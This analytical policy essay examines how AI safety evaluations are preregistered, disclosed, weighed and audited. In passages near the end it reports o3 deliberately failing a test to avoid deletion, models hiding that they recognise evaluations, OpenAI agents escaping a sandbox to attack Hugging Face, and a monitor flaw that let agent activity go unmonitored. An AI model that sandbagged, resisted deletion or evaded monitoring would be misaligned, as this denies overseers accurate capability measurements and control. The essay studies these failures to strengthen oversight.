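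Official guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator could ignore the guide and still present the results to anyone. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has also published advice on automated testing. That advice leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Testers have a great deal of discretion in all three areas.

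In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, a format for recording the context of an audit, such as who the auditors were and what access they had. This context helps readers judge a finished audit, but a form filled in afterwards cannot show what the auditors planned to do. Carro and colleagues similarly argue that Eval Factsheets, a related format, can make questionable practices look legitimate after the fact and give a false sense of quality.

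A strict selection requirement would go well beyond what most advocates of preregistration recommend. They mainly want readers to know which results came from a plan, and would let them decide how much weight to give the rest.

### Tests that have to adapt

Testers often don't know what to look for until they start. A red-teamer who notices that a model complies more readily with harmful requests during role-play will want to investigate further, and a plan that prevented that investigation would make the test worse.

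Testers who preregister can still explore. Both PREP-Eval and Vaccaro's template allow exploration, and both allow departures from the plan if the testers explain them. Vaccaro wants researchers to label exploratory work and keep it separate from confirmatory results, which come from the registered test. A staged plan can also include rules for adapting. In Vaccaro's example, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if the model gets fewer than 20% of answers right in a pilot, and switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. For unforeseen changes, testers could file a dated amendment and report the result with and without it, as with METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4.

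The distinction between exploratory and confirmatory results suits safety testing well. A single working attack proves that safeguards can fail, however the tester found it. But how well testing supports a claim that attacks rarely work depends on how long the testers looked, how skilled they were and when they stopped. A developer could register the number of testers, their hours and the stopping rule, and let the testers try any attack they liked within those limits.

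This requirement can cause delays. If exploratory work suggests that a new safeguard works well, the developer would need to run a second, registered test before relying on the finding, and may not have time to do so.

### Short release cycles

Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists recommended preregistration overall but said it could add stress and lengthen projects. A company that releases several models a year might find a new six-phase procedure for each test too burdensome.

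A standing protocol would avoid most of the delay. The developer would register one set of tests, budgets and scoring rules and apply it to the final version of every model, like the company with twelve fixed evaluations in the earlier example. New releases would not need a new plan, though any change would require a dated amendment. Carro and colleagues suggest a version in which a team decides at the outset which tests will guide development and which it will save for the finished model. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. This is plausible if settling the plan early avoids later arguments.

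Standing tests become less useful over time, however, because models improve until the questions are too easy, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. An outside evaluator could keep the questions secret and draw a fresh set for each release using a registered rule, so that the procedure would still be public.

A standing protocol also cannot cover a danger that nobody anticipated. If one appeared a week before release, the developer would have to write a short plan quickly or postpone the release. A delay of a few days seems justified if the danger is serious, but developers competing closely with others may disagree.

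### Readers who treat silence as bad news

Some economic theory suggests that no rule is necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who knows the quality of a product will reveal it voluntarily, because buyers would otherwise assume the worst.

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, with higher scores for safer systems. Everyone knows that each developer has a score, which it can publish at no cost or withhold but cannot fake. If all developers stayed silent, readers would assume the average score of 50, so any developer with a higher score would do better to publish it. Silence would then imply a score between 0 and 50, and readers would assume 25. Developers with scores above 25 would now publish, which would lower the assumed score to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling,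 continues until every developer with a score above zero has published it and readers take silence to mean a score of zero.

It depends on readers knowing that the score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if the seller might have no information to disclose. Let p be the probability, in readers' eyes, that the developer ran the test, and let x be the score, as a fraction of 100, below which a developer stays silent. Silent developers are then of two kinds. Some ran no test, with weight 1 − p and an expected score of 1/2. The others ran it and did badly, with weight px and an average score of x/2. A developer at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so x must equal the average for all silent developers:

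x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

This simplifies to px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. The solutions for different values of p are as follows.

| Probability that the test took place | Scores that developers withhold |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 10% | Below 49 |

If readers think there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, a developer that scored 5 can stay silent and readers will treat its system as if it had scored 41. Even if readers think the chance that it didn't run the test is only 1%, developers can hide the worst 9% of scores, which regulators most need to see.

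The doubt is usually much greater with AI systems, because readers do not have a list of the tests. A developer could have run thousands of combinations of task, prompt, budget and model version. If readers assumed that a system failed every test its developer did not mention, they would have to condemn every developer, so the assumption would not distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

A registered plan gives readers the list of tests they otherwise lack. Once a developer has committed to twelve tests, readers can see when a result is missing and assume the worst about it. In the model, this raises p to nearly 100% for those tests, which gives the developer a strong reason to publish all twelve results.

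Readers can see whether a developer has registered a plan, so sceptical readers could treat the lack of one as a bad sign even without a rule. This weakens the case for excluding unregistered results altogether. The rule matters if the people deciding are less sceptical. A board that wants to release a product, or an official with a week to read a long report, may well take a good result at face value.

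## The case for weighing all relevant evidence

A board that takes a hand-picked result at face value gives it too much weight. A selection requirement prevents this by excluding the result. The board could instead keep the result, give it less weight, and consider it alongside everything else known about the system.

Under the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947), how confident someone should be in a conclusion depends on all the evidence they have. They may ignore a fact only if it makes no difference to how confident they should be. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a preregistered test in English, and an outsider gets around its safeguards in Welsh without preregistering anything. An official who knows about both results but considers only the first will be more confident in the safeguards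 than their evidence justifies.

The way a result came to light is part of the evidence, so the principle does not require readers to take reported results at face value. In the earlier example, the reader who knew about the five runs applied the principle correctly by cutting the likelihood ratio of the reported pass from 3 to 1.2.

Excluding a weak result treats its likelihood ratio as exactly 1. This is usually wrong, and the error can be large when many weak results are excluded. Suppose ten users independently report worrying behaviour, each report is 1.25 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, and the reviewer starts at a 50% probability of danger. Together the reports multiply the odds of danger by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, which raises the probability to about 90%. A rule that excludes each report for being weak leaves the probability at 50%. If all ten users were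 repeating one rumour, though, their reports would count as one, and the probability would rise only to about 56%.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before a decision never makes the expected outcome worse. Supporters of a selection requirement can accept the proof and dispute its assumptions. It assumes that the decision-maker weighs every result correctly, which a busy official may not do. It also takes the evidence as given, whereas a selection requirement is meant to change what evidence developers produce. The case for weighing all the evidence therefore depends a good deal on how well reviewers can do that.

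### Looking for counter-evidence

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to look for evidence against their own products. Under its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023), they must do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence, such as a test showing that a product fails to meet a safety requirement. This goes further than a duty to disclose results, because a contractor that ran only tests its product was bound to pass could disclose every result and still break the rule.

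Contractors must also record any remaining shortfalls against the safety requirements and every way they found the product could fail, including those that turn out not to matter for the safety case. They must keep the assumptions, data and calculations behind their risk estimates so that someone else can reconstruct the estimates. The 2023 revision was supposed to change every "should" to "shall", but "should" remains in the sentence about highlighting unmet requirements.

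The standard works partly because the Ministry is the customer. The Ministry has to use the equipment, and its own officials decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An AI company's board, by contrast, profits from the release and hears about the risks from its own staff.

A duty to find and record counter-evidence does not specify how much weight that evidence should get. A conference paper on an earlier version of the standard, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, describes deciding whether the evidence is sufficient as "one of the most subtle questions" in building a safety argument.

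### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method for building safety cases that is meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. This bias is a natural risk because the people writing a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe. Outside reviewers can help, but they usually arrive late and visit only occasionally, so the method tries to counter the bias at every step.

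The method requires the team to search for "defeaters", or reasons for doubt, and write them down. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a successful attack on safeguards that the developer calls secure. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the developer may have tested an older version of the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the personal bias of the people involved as a possible defeater.

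The team must then show that each doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or knowingly accept the remaining risk. The case is complete when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

The team also weighs each piece of evidence by its likelihood under the claim and under the claim's negation. Besides the likelihood ratio, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a popular measure due to the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

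[P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] / [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and is near zero for weak evidence and negative for counter-evidence. In the five-variant example, a single preregistered pass scores 0.5, a pass picked from five runs scores about 0.09, and one pass out of five disclosed results scores almost −1.

Comparing the two likelihoods can expose selection even without numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an engineer who claims that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. An unreliable system would also pass that many eventually, if the engineer ignored its failures. The engineer therefore has to make the more precise claim that the system passed that many tests in a row and had no other failures. The comparison catches the same selective reporting that preregistration would, provided that the engineer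 makes the comparison honestly and can find out about the other failures.

Another technique is the counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the safety claim is false. This team has an easier job than the developer because one strong defeater is enough to refute the claim.

### What the DeepMind reviewers found

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming used this method. Bloomfield was on the team, so the review is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

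DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It presented tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* graded this evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. It found moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show either ability in DeepMind's own tests, but only weak confirmation that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

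A model that lacked the abilities being tested would fail, but a model that had them might also fail because it was bad at using the tools provided or deliberately underperformed. How strongly a failure indicates that a model lacks the abilities depends on how likely each kind of model is to fail. Other software in the real deployment might also supply information or skills that the model lacked in the test.

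The team also discounted overlapping evidence. DeepMind reported eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers thought there were about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two provided most of the support. This is a good argument for weighing the evidence, because reviewers applying only a publication or selection requirement would not have made these distinctions. All eleven situational awareness tests were public, and if DeepMind had preregistered them, all eleven would have counted.

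The reviewers also used evidence that no test plan would have included. DeepMind assumed that humans working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update, released without any stealth, crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost more than an estimated $2 billion in Britain alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. That example is weaker because the loss is below the review's $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might find it harder to get a change approved. Still, both are clearly relevant, and an official limited to registered evaluations would have to ignore them.

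The reviewers were less enthusiastic about the weighing itself. They published no likelihood ratios because they considered the numbers too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. The two members who did the weighing valued having to examine the evidence from different angles. The review says the outputs were "not directly useful" but recommends the exercise if time permits.

### Rules that produce evidence

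Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether the evidence of danger justifies regulating AI at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop that evidence from ever appearing.

Companies hold much of the information officials would need, and have little reason to reveal it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Companies may even avoid writing down dangers internally, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court. Evidence also accumulates faster for harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead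 engineers to neglect warnings.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents, and opponents of the law want to see published, preregistered studies of such incidents first. Few such studies exist because companies don't report the incidents. If the opponents win, there will still be few studies next year, and the same objection will apply.

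Casper and colleagues avoid this circle by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents or hire outside assessors. Limited evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation, because the rules produce evidence and place a comparatively light burden on developers. The paper lists 15 goals of this kind. If a registration threshold is too low, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms, which is much less harmful than missing a serious danger.

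Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers called for a "high evidentiary standard" for highly committal policy, but the two groups may be closer than this suggests. Casper and colleagues concede in a footnote that the article also wanted a registry, evaluations and incident reports, though without giving regulators a definite role in them. They also complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers who knew about these ties might give the article less weight, but they would have no reason to disregard it.

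This argument shows that officials should not need registered studies before they start collecting information, but not that they should accept a developer's unregistered evidence of safety. One of its premises, that companies disclose selectively, is a reason against accepting that evidence. If the premise is true, the available evidence is biased, and weighing all of it carefully may still give a biased answer.

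### A one-sided rule

As a compromise, a developer could rely only on preregistered results to claim that its system is safe, while reviewers would consider evidence of danger from any source. This rule follows naturally from the previous section's argument, which gives reason to distrust unregistered results only when they are reassuring.

The main justification for the rule is that releasing a dangerous system is worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose delaying a safe system causes 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one causes 50. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected harm of 50p and delaying it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Release is better only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%.

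In the table, an unregistered failure is three times as likely if the system is dangerous, and an honestly reported pass is three times as likely if it is safe. A pass picked from five runs is 1.2 times as likely if the system is safe, as in the earlier example.

| What the reviewer knows | Chance of danger | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
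| Registered tests put the danger at 1% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.99 | Release |
| The same, plus an unregistered failure | 2.9% | 1.47 | 0.97 | Delay |
| Registered tests put the danger at 5% | 5.0% | 2.50 | 0.95 | Delay |
| The same, plus an honest unregistered pass | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.98 | Release |
| The same, plus a pass picked from five | 4.2% | 2.10 | 0.96 | Delay |

The unregistered failure is fairly weak evidence, and the system is still 97% likely to be safe. But the failure changes which decision is right, so a rule that excluded it would do harm.

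Unregistered passes are different because the reviewer cannot tell an honest one from a selected one. Ignoring an honest pass leads to an unnecessary delay, and the loss is only 0.12 greater than from releasing the system (0.98 − 0.86). Trusting a selected pass leads to a release, and the loss is 1.14 greater than from delaying (2.10 − 0.96). This difference is about ten times as large, so the reviewer does better to ignore all unregistered passes if more than roughly one in ten is selected. Even someone who accepts the principle of total evidence can therefore support excluding them. In this example, an unregistered pass would be too weak to change the decision anyway, and the rule saves the reviewer from arguing about it.

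The conclusion depends on how harmful a dangerous release is compared with a delay. If the system were a medical tool and delay caused as many deaths as a dangerous release, the threshold would be 50%, and none of the results in the table would affect the decision. A reviewer would then have no reason to favour warnings over reassurance.

A reviewer can consider a warning without believing it. If a rival company had run hundreds of attacks to find one failure, the likelihood ratio might be close to 1, and the system in the first row could still go ahead. The reviewer would have to ask how the rival found the failure, and critics could take up a lot of the reviewer's time if they sent enough weak warnings.

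Some results are also hard to classify as either warnings or reassurances, because a test showing that one model is more dangerous than another is both. The rule would have to depend on how someone uses a result, so that a critic of the more dangerous model could cite an unregistered comparison but the developer of the safer model could not.

More seriously, the rule discourages exploration. An unregistered test can only hurt the developer, because reviewers would count a failure against the system but give no credit for a pass. A cautious legal department might tell engineers to stop running exploratory tests, just as lawyers already advise them not to put dangers in writing. The British defence standard suggests a remedy, which is to require developers to look for counter-evidence as well as record it. An auditor could then treat an unusually short list of problems as a sign that the company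 hadn't looked.

### Who controls the weighing

The main objection to weighing all the evidence is that it gives too much freedom to whoever does the weighing. A developer can call an unwelcome result irrelevant or an artefact of a bad test. An official under pressure to approve a system can do the same, and one who dislikes the company can exaggerate a minor failure. A fixed rule for excluding evidence may be crude, but outsiders can at least see whether the official followed it.

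One reply is to require decision-makers to give written reasons. Others can then compare those reasons with the evidence and notice if an official dismissed one test for having few samples but relied on another that had fewer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also want decision-makers to explain why their understanding is sufficient, admit what they do not understand, and show that they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the argument. They tried this on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI and human extinction. They have devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

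Written reasons don't prevent someone from deciding first and justifying the decision afterwards. AI makes this easier, since it can produce a coherent justification that nobody involved understands. Admitting doubts does not guarantee that anyone acts on them either. DeepMind listed many of the weaknesses in its safety case, including the possibility that the model was deliberately underperforming, but still predicted that the case would hold for the near future. The outside reviewers complained that the safety case neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

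Structured weighing is meant to limit discretion by breaking one large judgement into many small ones, but the results can look more objective than they are. Graydon and Holloway studied twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that all of them could give implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite the study, mostly recommend grades such as low, medium and high instead. A simpler method is to count how many of the identified doubts the team has resolved, for example nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that nobody has defined how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence. A developer could also improve its score by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

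Small differences in judgement can decide the outcome. In the table above, a reviewer who starts at 5% should release the system if an unregistered pass has a likelihood ratio above about 2.6. An official who wants to approve it need only argue for 2.7 rather than 2.5, and no outsider could prove the figure wrong. Strict confidence requirements may also be hard to meet. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to seven components of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures, and a full safety case has many more components.

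Independent challenge probably does more to restrain a biased reviewer than either written reasons or numbers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. That is also a bias, but it offsets the developer's, and readers can check the reviewers' best objections, such as the one about the CrowdStrike outage, without having to trust them.

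Researchers disagree somewhat about how to organise the challenge. Some want people to review documents called "risk cases" alongside AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that the defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally an alternative to safety cases rather than a companion. They also discuss a more basic objection from Greenblatt, who believes that writing AI safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that the criticism applies to safety cases that a company writes just before release.

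Challengers also need time and access. The DeepMind review produced only one round of comments in three months, and many companies would not want to wait that long before a release. The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from its publications. They never saw a description of the complete system, the hazard analysis or the details of how staff would oversee the model, and had to write their own versions of some of these. They could discount an overlapping or narrow test because they could read about it, but they could not weigh a result that DeepMind had not shown them.

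## The case for complete disclosure to a reviewer instead of publication

A reviewer who sees every result can correct for selection even if the public sees only a summary. A developer that ran forty evaluations would give the reviewer all forty, much as drug companies give regulators complete trial files, and the reviewer would notice that the ten most reassuring were not typical. The file would also include exploratory and abandoned tests, which a registered plan leaves out.

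Outsiders can learn more from even a one-word verdict by such a reviewer than from a published result. In the earlier five-variant example, suppose the reviewer sees all five results and approves the system only if it passed at least four tests. A safe system would get approval 92% of the time and a dangerous one 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 30, so an outsider who started at 50% should now be 97% confident that the system is safe. A published pass that the developer picked from the five results would justify only 55% confidence.

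The 97% figure depends on a complete file, an honest reviewer and independent tests. If the tests overlap as much as in the earlier middle case, it falls to 85%.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors get more access and accept fewer claims without checking them.

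| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of the model and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | The auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Undisclosed training runs, and problems in anything they did not sample |
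| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

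An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to believe what the company says about itself. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch a company cherry-picking favourable results only at AAL-2 or above. They expect an AAL-3 audit to expose most concealment, but they name selective disclosure only among the things an AAL-4 audit can detect.

This is a serious problem for the position, which depends on the file being complete. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 with heavy investment from companies and governments. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford that, so access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

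Auditors can check for missing results by drawing random entries from the company's logs. If 5% of the test runs in a log are missing from the file, a sample of 59 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling won't reveal tests that the company kept out of the log. Auditors could also compare the file with records of computing power, but evaluations usually need much less of it than training runs, so they are easier to hide. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protected channels and rewards for employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

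A complete file on one model can still mislead if the company is running a more dangerous version internally. Some advocates of complete disclosure therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it never releases.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees who assess risks. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two proposals are not independent.

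In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. It also found that the system did not monitor the subagents to which agents delegate parts of their work. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day. A duty to publish existing results would not have revealed these flaws, because Anthropic did not know about them.

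Even a reviewer with a complete file may not have time to read it. In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

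Both assessments were one-off. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will invite evaluators when they expect favourable findings, and recommend continuous assessment. Evaluators would get relevant information by default, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to ongoing access of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised evaluators employee-like access.

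Charnock and colleagues describe four grades of public disclosure:

- nothing, not even that the assessment took place
- a statement that it took place, with its purpose and dates
- a summary of the findings, the evaluators' access and the main limitations
- a detailed report that includes the methods and supporting evidence

They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every three months, so they see private access as adding to publication, not replacing it. Brundage and colleagues would require less to be published. The full report would go to the board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators, and the company would publish a summary that the auditor had certified as fair. Without that certification, the company might make the summary rosier than the full report.

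Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues want similar limits, and want evaluators to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

Some findings are both sensitive and unfavourable. Anthropic could reasonably have asked METR to leave out the name of the setting until it had fixed the flaw, but under this rule it could not have hidden the gap in its monitoring. "Commercially sensitive" is the most worrying category, because almost any serious safety failure is bad for business. Someone other than the developer needs to settle disputes over what can be withheld, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration.

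### What publication costs

Publishing a test can make it useless. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may learn a published test's questions and answers before taking it. Researchers call this contamination. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing looked impressive, but GPT-4 may have learned from the TikZ drawings of many animals that people had already posted online.

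When a model has learned the contents of a published safety test, the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised a quiz about weapons will look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. A model that has learned to refuse a published list of harmful requests will look safer than it is. If it refuses 80% of new requests but has learned to refuse every request on half of the list, it will score 90% on the list.

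*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping part of each test set secret. In the post's example, a model that had learned half the questions would score 100% on that half and 80% on the secret half, and the difference would expose the contamination. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The post offers no measurements of how much contamination changes scores, so it is hard to say how large the problem is for safety tests.

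Evaluators may also need to keep their questions secret from the developer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every question an evaluator sends. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of "mutual privacy", because each side needs information or assurances that the other wants to withhold. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without permission. Evaluators could also plant distinctive strings in the test set to help detect a broken promise.

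Another worry is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic published with the model in 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who rely on the model to mention it would now miss more cases.

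Some models also act on this awareness. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail.

These results concern tests in general and do not show that publication makes tests easier to recognise. Publication plausibly does, because a model's training data may describe a published test. But a model may also recognise a secret test from its artificial set-up, so secrecy is at best a partial solution.

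The strongest reason for secrecy is that some tests contain dangerous information. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include detailed correct answers, and a successful attack on a model's safeguards also shows others how to misuse the model. Nobody can reliably withdraw such details once they are public. ISED would give the public a description of how the evaluator built and validated the test, perhaps with invented examples. Trusted bodies such as governments could see more, and developers might need full details of any vulnerabilities to fix them.

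These reasons justify withholding questions, methods and attacks, but they rarely justify withholding the fact that a test took place or its overall result. A developer could disclose, without revealing any questions, that it ran twelve biology tests and that its safeguards failed two. ISED itself recommends transparency by default.

### Committing to a secret test in advance

An evaluator can prove that it wrote a secret test by a certain date if it publishes a cryptographic hash of the test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a different file that produces it.

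1. The evaluator puts the questions, scoring rule, model version and pass mark in a file and adds a long random string. Without the random string, an outsider could work out the contents of a simple file by guessing. If the file contained only a pass mark from 0 to 100, for example, the outsider could hash all 101 possibilities.
2. The evaluator publishes the hash, and an independent service records the date.
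3. The evaluator runs the test.
4. The evaluator shows the file to a reviewer, or publishes it once secrecy no longer matters.
5. The reviewer calculates the file's hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the evaluator has not changed the file since the recorded date.

PRML is a tool that automates the hashing, dating and checking. Its developer says it shows only that someone fixed the pass mark before the test, not that the result is correct. Showing even that requires knowing when the test took place, and the tool cannot yet link the file to evidence from the run. The developer is raising money on the crowdfunding site Manifund, but by late August 2026 the project had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot. One assurance firm told the developer that its own assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. That should be enough if the reviewer holds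 a dated copy of the plan, though it would not satisfy someone who distrusts the reviewer.

A matching hash does not show that the test was good, that the evaluator followed the protocol, or that nobody had tried the test privately beforehand. It also does not show how many other protocols the evaluator registered. A developer could hash 101 files that differ only in their pass mark, score 73, and then reveal the file with a pass mark of 70, and its hash would match.

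As with private preregistration, the remedy is to show how many plans each company has filed. A public log of hashes could do this here, but it would work only if a reviewer could demand the file behind each hash. A company might still register some hashes under another name, so the reviewer would also need to check its internal records.

More advanced cryptography could let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data to anyone, including an auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising but say it must become much more efficient before companies can use it at scale.

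### Who checks the reviewer

Outsiders who cannot see the file have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, and that trust can be misplaced. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

In the five-variant example, suppose there is some chance that the reviewer approves every system regardless of the evidence. Otherwise, the reviewer approves only systems that pass at least four of the five tests.

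| Chance that the reviewer approves everything | Outsiders' belief in safety after approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% |

A pass on one preregistered public test justifies a belief of 75%. The confidential review is more informative than that pass unless the chance of a rubber stamp exceeds about 29%, or 17% if the tests overlap as in the middle case. The review is more informative than a pass that the developer picked from five tests unless that chance exceeds about 81%. An imperfect reviewer is therefore much better than selective publication, but not necessarily better than one simple test that the developer announced in advance.

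Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a body that inspects AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is a good answer to the objection that reviewers may gain from approving everything, because they have less to gain if they expect someone to repeat their work. Setting up such a body could take years, though, and some of those proposing it work for organisations that would benefit from more demand for audits.

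### Access and the right to publish

Reviewers depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and a reviewer who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing access rights in advance and banning payments tied to the findings. They also suggest rotating staff between reviews and requiring a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a developer they assessed. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. But as long as participation is voluntary, the developer can still decline the next review.

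Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but courts can override it. A US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so developers would still have a legal reason to avoid describing dangers in writing.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms, though the evaluators discussed the significance of the redactions in their report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers the Anthropic assessment, without their approval. Even so, the report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

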